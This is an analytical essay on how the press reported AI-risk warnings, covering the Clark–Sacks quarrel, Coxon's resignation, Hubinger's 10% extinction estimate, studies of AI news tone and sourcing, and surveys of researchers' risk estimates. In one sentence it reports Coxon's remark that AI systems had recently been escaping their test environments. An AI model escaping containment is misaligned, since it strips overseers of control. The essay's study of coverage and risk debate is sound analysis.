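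Clark himself published the text of his conference talk in his newsletter, Import AI, under the title *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X the next day: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement defending the company's record and pointing out that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

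News outlets then covered the quarrel, and they had no need to exaggerate it. Clark had used the word "creature" and put "fear" in his title, and Sacks had used "fear-mongering". More context wouldn't have helped, because Sacks had the entire talk available and was disputing Clark's motives for giving it, not objecting to a misleading extract. Readers who concluded that Clark and Sacks were far apart were right. The two disagree about whether states should regulate AI and whether Anthropic can be trusted to advise on it.

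### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Later in the thread he wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and said this could happen by the end of the decade.

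Coxon's full argument was less sweeping than these lines. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but had not called it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone to build such systems.

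Coxon chose the alarming lines himself and wanted reporters to see them. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything. His thread also contains a complaint about the press that is almost the reverse of Tegmark's. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If that is right, their published quotes make them seem less worried than they are. The claim rests on conversations nobody else can check, but Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly supported it, writing that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

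Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), answered the same night. Maxwell (2026) embedded his whole reply in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. It begins "Jacob is correct here" and then says "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger gave the odds as his own view ("I personally think"), putting them above 10% over the next ten years. "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," he wrote in the last sentence, "but we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", adding that they "are not clearly on track to".

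Headlines used the first half of Hubinger's quotation. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* was careful, since it kept "more than" and put quotation marks only around words that Hubinger had written. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also gave the ten-year timeframe and Coxon's line about gambling. Sky News used nearly the same words, without the timeframe, for a story that the radio station Gaydio carried on its website. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put quotation marks around a complete sentence that Hubinger never wrote, although it is a fair paraphrase of him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gave no number.

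| Headline | Figure | Ten-year limit | Anthropic "trying its best" | No plan yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News | More than 10% | No | No | No |
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Sky News, on Gaydio | More than 10% | No | No | No |
| PinkNews | More than 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Maxwell | 10% | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | None | No | No | No |

A headline has room for about a dozen words, so some omission was unavoidable. Including "trying its best" would have made the headline a little more comforting, while including the lack of a plan would have made it more alarming. The lack of a plan is arguably the bigger news, because Hubinger can know whether his team has a plan with more certainty than he can know the probability of extinction. Restoring only half of the missing sentence would mislead readers. Tom's Hardware came close to doing so in its opening sentence,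 which says that Hubinger "reassured the public" that the company was trying its best, when he had used that phrase in the course of admitting that its best might not be enough.

The missing sentence also contained the main difference between the two men. Coxon had left because he thought Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, while Hubinger, who was staying, thought it was trying. Headlines that dropped the sentence made their disagreement look smaller than it was.

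Most of the articles were fuller than their headlines. Axios and Maxwell both printed Hubinger's full reply. PinkNews, Sky News and a report published by GDN Online also said that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about AI systems improving themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. The Next Web explained that the figure was a personal estimate and not a company forecast, that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers would put it far lower. It also correctly stated that Hubinger's post was not "an out-of-context clip", but it made his wording slightly more definite. He had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a solution, and the article reported him as saying that the company was not on a path to one.

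Some reporters toned the posts down. The Associated Press story that ran on the websites of Fortune (2026) and PBS changed "The people building AI" to "some working on AI development", and "could kill us all" to "could threaten human life". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) has an alarming title, but its first sentence says only that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which understates the stated estimate of more than one in ten.

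Other writers made the posts stronger or merged them. In the summary of The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, Hubinger warns that "his company believes" AI could kill everyone within a decade. He had said "we" about the possibility and "I personally" about the odds and the date. The headline writer added the *Terminator* comparison, the kind that Russell tries to prevent before he gives an interview.

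The most drastic rewriting came from a critic, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that systems built on today's language models can become superintelligent. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quoted Hubinger's reply in full and then treated it as a threat. Newport thought the danger came from a narrow class of hacking agents that companies could simply stop building. That is a serious argument, but he also wrote that Anthropic's staff "declared that they have no interest in stopping", and nobody says so in the posts he quotes. Readers could check this against the full quotation a few lines above.

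### How people received the posts

By 15 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the copy embedded in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Hubinger's passed 10 million within about a day. Lichtenberg compared this with earlier resignations. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI with a similar warning and got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic saying that "the world is in peril" and got about a million. Coxon's argument was not new, and he was less senior than Leike. Wired asked Coxon why his posts had spread when others hadn't. He said it was "basically a question of timing", because AI systems had recently been escaping from their test environments.

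Lichtenberg thought the timing also mattered, and gave public anger over data centres as a further reason. He also described what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and so more people repeat it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg noted that a cascade can also create "the appearance of far more agreement than may actually exist", an error that Tegmark's claim does not cover.

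Several colleagues agreed with Coxon in public. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also reported support from researchers at OpenAI. The opposition it described came mainly from a Pentagon official, who dismissed the warning as a doom loop. But Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger when he asked for an international treaty on AI.

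Many critics thought that the posts were advertising. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of it could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were about to sell shares to the public. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any of his equity. It is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who still worked there. But telling investors that the company may help to kill them, and has no plan to avoid it, seems unlikely to raise the share price, and The Information thought that the post might complicate the sale. Anthropic at first declined to comment, but later said that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". MacInnes, in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, was not very reassured by this reply.

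Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, objected instead that Coxon had reached a very definite conclusion for someone with "six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months and in the industry for three years. The mistake came from Bremmer's own reply, which shows that errors in a debate don't always come from journalists.

The criticism of Hubinger's number was better. Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, argued that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) therefore asked researchers to stop giving such numbers, rather than asking reporters to quote them better. Axios' *AI's extinction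 debate breaks containment* made a related point about p(doom), researchers' term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Inside a lab, 10% can be a way of saying that one is very uncertain, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

This misunderstanding is real, and an accurate quotation can produce it. Adding that the figure is a judgement and that colleagues give very different ones would help only a little, because Hubinger did mean that the risk was intolerably high by the standards of aircraft. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's thread was one more doomsday post that left people anxious and unsure what to do next. More careful reporting could not have fixed that either, because the complaint is about what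 Coxon wrote.

### Who selected the words

| Case | Who selected the provocative words | Kind of quote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, 2015 | Reporters and headline writers | Paraphrase that the letter doesn't support; in Popular Science, a quote unrepresentative of the institute |
| Drone story, 2023 | The speaker, then the conference's hosts, then reporters | Accurate quote of an untrue statement |
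| Hinton, 2023 | A reporter | Representative but incomplete, with a misleading implication |
| Newton's two camps, 2024 | A columnist, in his own words | No quote; a label that misrepresents Marcus |
| Clark, 2025 | The speaker; an opponent added "fear-mongering" | Representative yet provocative |
| Coxon, 2026 | The speaker | Representative of Coxon, and provocative |
| Hubinger, 2026 | The speaker; headline writers shortened it and an opponent recast it | Representative yet provocative; incomplete in headlines |

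None of the main quotations was taken out of context in the strict sense that the Russell quotation in Slate was. Journalists caused the trouble over the open letter, Hinton's resignation and Newton's column, and shared the blame for the drone story. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, by contrast, Clark, Coxon and Hubinger wrote their own words and published them publicly in full, and people were alarmed by the parts they had chosen to emphasise. Hubinger, for example, put the killing of all humans in his first sentence, with an exclamation mark.

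A defender of Tegmark's claim could answer that these speakers wrote what they had learned the press rewards. That is plausible for Coxon, who went to the Wall Street Journal first, and for Clark, who used to be a reporter. But it is hard to test, because someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone would probably write much the same thing even without press coverage. Such posts can also win attention directly on social media. Leike's and Sharma's similar warnings reached much smaller audiences, which suggests that readers and the software that ranks posts mostly determined which warnings spread in 2026.

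All six cases better fit the narrower claim that provocative statements about AI spread further than careful ones, whoever selects them. That claim gives organisers much less reason to keep reporters out of a meeting.

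## What studies of AI news coverage find

Researchers have studied AI news beyond the famous cases by collecting thousands of articles and counting the warnings in them, the kinds of risk they mention and the people they quote. Some conclude that the news has become alarmist, and others that it is too respectful of AI companies.

### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

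The researchers ran the 49,120 sentences that mention AI through software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the part each phrase plays in it. For example, the software labels "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as a warning, with artists as the speaker. The researchers then counted the labels connected with danger.

The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Part of that rise may only reflect longer discussions of AI, since the average article's mentions of AI also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8, and each mention could receive a danger label. Danger labels as a share of all labels, a fairer measure, rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share of warnings tripled.

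A sentence about danger can describe AI as a protection against it, so two people also read 200 danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, cheating and other misuse. The share of sentences about vague threats from AI in general roughly doubled, to about 30%.

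The language did become more alarming, but reporters may not have caused this. In the same six months, an open letter called for a pause in AI development and Hinton left Google, so even fair coverage would have contained more warnings. Counting warnings can't distinguish between a reporter who picks the one frightening line from an interview and one who interviews somebody who came to give a warning. Journalists do sometimes add drama themselves. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts was a common theme in all three newspapers it discusses, which are from the US, the Netherlands and Brazil.

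*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examines 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. To compare their tone with that of other news, the study also includes 4,000 articles that contained the search terms but were about something else. Piper and Pearman used two language models to assess the tone of each article and generate a moral for it, as if it were a fable.

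Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI had cautionary morals more often than those from other regions, by 15.1 percentage points. But North American news was more negative in general. An AI article there had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for a comparison article from the same newspapers and less than 15% for an AI article from any other region. After they adjusted for tone, the difference in caution shrank to 5.0 points.

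### Which risks make the news

Negative articles about AI may cover lost jobs, faked videos or human extinction, and Tegmark's complaint was mainly about extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the risks in English-language news from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to look for harms in 31,252 articles, and it detected them in 12,385, or about 40%. Of the American articles that reported harms, 37.3% mentioned social, economic or environmental damage, 31.1% mentioned misuse by malicious people, and only 20.0% mentioned failures or dangerous abilities of the systems themselves, the category that includes loss of control.

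The same researchers measured existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 27 countries over the same period. It draws on the same news database, so it is not independent confirmation. Among 42,853 articles about AI, GPT-4o identified 16,312 that reported harms. Of those, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 7.24% mentioned existential risk, or just under 3% of the whole collection. This last figure is rough, because the model often disagreed with the human coders about categories, and most of the articles the team wanted were behind paywalls or missing. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI news is mostly about existential risk.

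The six-country study also looked at 7,893 American articles and found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. Outlets could also mean different things by the same risk. On the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction, and left-leaning ones about how easily users could get past ChatGPT's guardrails. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, and left-leaning ones of mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. Someone who reads only one kind of outlet could badly misjudge what the other side worries about, even if every quotation is accurate. But Allaham and colleagues give examples of these contrasts rather than counts, and they compare outlets, not experts.

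### Who gets quoted

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 project for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The outlets often asserted that AI would transform public life while barely acknowledging that anyone disputed its effects.

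A follow-up study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the US. Ten scholars received 70% of the attention in both countries, according to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues.

In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) describe a study of Canadian newspaper coverage between 2012 and 2021 that included interviews with journalists. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while Hawking, the most cited critic, was mentioned 71 times. One journalist asked who could speak about AI better than "the one who is actually making it". In *Freezing out* (2023), the same three researchers call AI a "cold controversy" because established media don't normally report the disputes found in research.

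*Robots vs algorithms* (2022), a study of AI controversies based on a large collection of media texts, describes criticism of AI as most apparent in the media. However, it compares the media with expert reports and promotional books, which would be expected to contain little criticism.

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society groups accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles in the sample, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

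Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. This matters more for Tegmark's claim than the percentages do, because a professor with moderate views would look like the opponent of an engineer who held much the same ones. However, this is a qualitative observation about one newspaper, and none of these studies measures how often AI articles use a conflict frame, which presents the issue mainly as a fight between people or camps.

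For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had coders read 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was generally cautious, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. This may not mean that other sources make reporters more critical, because stories about product launches tend to quote only the company and would probably be positive anyway.

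### How coverage can be alarming and show little dispute

Suppose the head of Northlake AI warns that the company's next model could help terrorists, and a reporter prints the warning without contacting anyone else. The article is alarming, its only source is from industry, and it includes no disagreement. Ryazanov and colleagues would count a warning, Brennen and Nielsen would count an industry source, and both would be right. The 2023 extinction statement gave reporters a real story of this kind, because the heads of three leading AI companies signed it.

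Relying on a few sources also means that the tone of coverage can change quickly when those sources change their views. Dandurand and colleagues describe Bengio and Hinton as advocates of AI who were disproportionately quoted. By mid-2023 both were warning about it, so a reporter who kept quoting only them would have shifted from promoting AI to warning about it without finding a new source.

How alarming an article sounds depends on the average level of worry among the people it quotes, while their apparent disagreement depends on how widely those levels vary. For example, a reader could score each remark from 0 (unworried) to 10 (terrified) in an article that gives worriers and sceptics equal space.

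| What the reporter prints | Worriers' score | Sceptics' score | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical remarks from both | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| The most alarming remarks from both | 8.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 3 |
| The most alarming from worriers, the most dismissive from sceptics | 8.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Typical remarks from worriers only | 7 | None quoted | 7 | None visible |

Studies of tone detect changes in the average. The third row shows the distortion Tegmark described. The gap has doubled, but the average is the same as for typical remarks, so a study of tone could miss the distortion. In the second and fourth rows, such a study would find more alarm even though the apparent disagreement stayed the same or vanished.

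### Too much panic or too much trust

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has analysed discussion of technology for two decades, argues that the media amplify what she calls AI panic. In the Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she writes that readers mostly hear that AI will save everyone or kill everyone, and that the second story prevails because people click on it. Her examples include a June 2023 Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a Guardian writer who said his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as his article on best-case scenarios. She also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI.

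The 13% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a headline that isn't positive may be neutral. The Guardian's figures show what readers chose, not what newspapers mostly print, and in the Upworthy trials, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks. The comparison of news before and after ChatGPT supports Weiss-Blatt's claim about the direction of change. The 3% figure from Allaham and colleagues suggests that she overstates how much of the news is about extinction. However, that figure counts a Time cover the same as a short item on a local site, and she could fairly reply that people remember the cover.

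Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters rarely explain where the warnings come from. Many of the people giving them belong to two overlapping movements: rationality, which tries to improve reasoning and long-term thinking, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. A few very rich donors have paid for much of their work on AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning and who funds them. This is reasonable advice, but none of these studies measured how often reporters already follow it.

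Rasmus Nielsen, former director of the Reuters Institute, has nearly the opposite worry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he accepts that sensational coverage of killer robots is plentiful, but argues that AI news as a whole follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, argues in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that outlets rarely go back to check whether an AI product worked as described. Some of the hype comes from developers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) points out that the developers of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, called it "superhuman" in their own paper.

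The counts of sources support Nielsen's argument, as does the finding that articles are more positive when developers or vendors are the only sources. The cautious tone of the three American newspapers is evidence against it, at least for the best-known outlets. Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt agree more than either suggests, since both accuse reporters of trusting their sources too much. Weiss-Blatt is concerned with sources who warn about AI and Nielsen with those who sell it, though some people have done both since 2023.

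Timing explains part of the dispute, because the British and Canadian counts stop before ChatGPT's release and most of Weiss-Blatt's examples come from after it. Timing can't explain the whole dispute, because Barakat's figure for industry sources is from 2024. The large samples end in 2024 at the latest, so they can't show whether the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger in 2026 was typical.

### The comparison nobody has made

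Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the quotes in AI coverage with everything else the speakers said, which would be necessary to find out whether reporters choose unrepresentative or out-of-context quotes. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team contrasted the answers with "doomer" headlines, but it measured only the researchers' views and not the news coverage.

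In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They also held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Software grouped related words from the articles and tweets into topics, which the interviewers discussed with the professionals. Three debates came up repeatedly: whether people should build AI from explicit rules or let it learn from data, whether it is a tool or something like a colleague, and whether to slow or speed up its development.

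When the professionals talked about moral questions, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. No reporter had edited those interviews, so journalism can't be the only reason people's remarks about AI sound one-sided. The interviewees were mostly managers, data scientists and other practitioners Anthis had found through LinkedIn events, not the people quoted in the articles, so the study can't show what a newspaper leaves out when it quotes someone.

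To show this, a study could start with events that have a complete public record, such as filmed talks, parliamentary hearings and long podcasts. Software can already extract expert quotes from news in bulk and match different spellings of a name, as in *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023). The researchers could then find each quote in its transcript, as Tan and colleagues did with presidential debates. Raters who didn't know which passages had appeared in the news would score how worried the speaker sounded in each quote and each full talk.

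The key figure would be the gap between worriers and sceptics in their quotes minus the gap in their full talks. If the quotes were 6 points apart and the talks 3, the choice of quotes would have added 3 points of apparent disagreement. The researchers would need to sort people into worriers and sceptics beforehand, perhaps with a questionnaire, because sorting them by their quotes would help produce the gap being measured.

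Any short extract can misrepresent a long talk, so the study should also score random passages of the same length. If these exaggerated the gap as much as the published quotes did, the cause would be brevity and not the reporters' choice of quotes. To test for missing context, half of the raters could read each quote as printed and half could read it with the sentences on either side. The researchers could then compare what the two groups thought the speaker had claimed.

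None of this would detect bias in the choice of speakers. To detect it, the researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to a random sample of AI researchers, most of whom no newspaper has ever quoted, and compare their answers with those of the people who are quoted.

Private interviews would be the hardest part to study because often only the reporter has a recording. Scientists could record their own calls, with the reporter's consent, and share the recordings with researchers after publication. Careless reporters would be the least likely to agree, so the results would probably still make the press look better than it is.

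## How far AI researchers actually disagree

To judge whether reporters exaggerate disagreement among AI researchers, readers need to know how much the researchers actually disagree, which depends on the subject. Two researchers may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or only about when dangerous systems will arrive. They may agree on both and still want to spend money on different problems or support different laws. They may also distrust each other's motives, which a survey of their probability estimates wouldn't reveal.

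### Gates, Horvitz and Ng

In April 2015, Eric Horvitz, then head of research at Microsoft, suggested that the press had overstated an early dispute between him and Bill Gates about AI. The Week had called Gates's view "contradictory" to Horvitz's. Horvitz said on the radio programme Science Friday that he and Gates had recently discussed the subject for quite a while, and that both felt they agreed that the issues needed attention, despite press stories "that put us at different poles", according to the transcript in Galef (2015), *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*.

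This supports Tegmark's claim that coverage made the debate look more controversial than it was, but the agreement was modest, since two people can both want the issues studied and still expect very different results. Horvitz added that he was largely optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, whereas Gates had said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. Horvitz was also speaking about his company's co-founder, which can make it harder to disagree publicly.

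Tegmark thought that Ng, too, differed from the worriers mainly on timing. That was a fair reading of the Mars remark, which is about when work on the problem becomes useful, but it fits Ng's later statements less well. In a 2023 letter, Ng wrote that he struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction, which is a claim about probability. By that October, the dispute was also about motives. The Australian Financial Review ran the headline "Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger", referring to Ng, who co-founded Google Brain. The article is cited in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay about feuds in the field. A headline is poor evidence of anyone's exact words, but Ng wrote the letter himself. Either timing was never his whole objection, or his objection grew as the technology improved.

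### What 2,778 researchers said in 2023

The best-known survey of the field dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The main version asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked only about disasters that result from people's inability to control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years.

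The median answer was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. This is odd, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different people to each version, so some of the variation probably comes from the wording or from chance.

The spread within each version was much larger. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the main version, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the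 human experts.

But many of them were both hopeful and worried. When asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. A reporter could accurately quote the same optimist saying something hopeful or something frightening.

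Estimates of timing also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some people how likely such machines were by a given year, and asked others in which year the likelihood would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied an even chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied an even chance in 17. A sceptic and a worrier whose estimates seem to be 17 years apart may therefore have answered different questions.

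Some disagreement about timing is real, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave only 30%.

In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they were divided over how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current pace and 39% faster progress. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* could attract people on both sides of that divide because it calls for reducing the risk without specifying how large it is or what governments should do.

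Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Tegmark attributed a similar position to Ng, so he was describing a common view even if it wasn't quite Ng's. However, 55% also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, which is compatible with sharing some of those concerns.

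### How the press reported the survey

News outlets reduced these findings to one number. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that, according to over 1,500 researchers, "there is a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The 5% is the middle of a wide range of answers, not a figure the researchers agreed on. The article also dropped the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which narrowed a broad category of disasters to extinction alone. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's leader, includes the claim that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, although three in ten respondents had not said so.

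These reports were alarming, but they made researchers look more united than they were, which is the opposite of the fault Tegmark described.

Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey, had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Scientific American's headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*,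 was firmer than the line beneath it, which says only that the survey "may have been biased".

Grace told the magazine that the public should know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She answered the critics at more length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Grace also separately analyzed the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so a high response rate among people already worried about AI can't explain the result.

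That is a good answer to the suspicion about who took part, but a weaker one to Dietterich. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject can't give much of an expert opinion on it, and may be especially likely to take a cue from the question. The FAQ mentions an earlier experiment in which people saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that it may not be real. She also concedes that many respondents may have had disasters other than extinction in mind, so summarising the result as "risk of extinction" can mislead.

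The survey is therefore better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than that its probability is about 5%.

### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

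The team's article for Responsible AI UK asked in its headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because it asked people for their greatest worry, not all their worries. Three imaginary groups of 100 researchers show how the number who call the threat their greatest worry can differ from the number who worry about it at all.

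| What the 100 researchers think | Median probability of extinction | Share naming it as their top worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All say 5%, and all worry most about fraud, which is already happening | 5% | 0% |
| 97 say 5% and worry most about fraud; 3 say 50% and worry most about extinction | 5% | 3% |
| 97 say 0% and worry most about fraud; 3 say 50% and worry most about extinction | 0% | 3% |

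The second group's answers would support both headlines. A person can think a 5% chance of extinction is appalling and still name another harm because it is certain, nearer, or part of their own work.

The 2023 survey contains a similar ranking. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when the researchers ranked the developments by extreme concern. A reporter could have used the same data to write that AI researchers worry more about false information than about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

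The 3% also depends on how finely the London team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to at most 12%, since one answer could go into up to three categories. That total would exceed malicious use, the top category, but it would overcount these worries, because one answer under advanced AI was only "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). However one groups the answers, loss of control and extinction were the main worry of a small minority.

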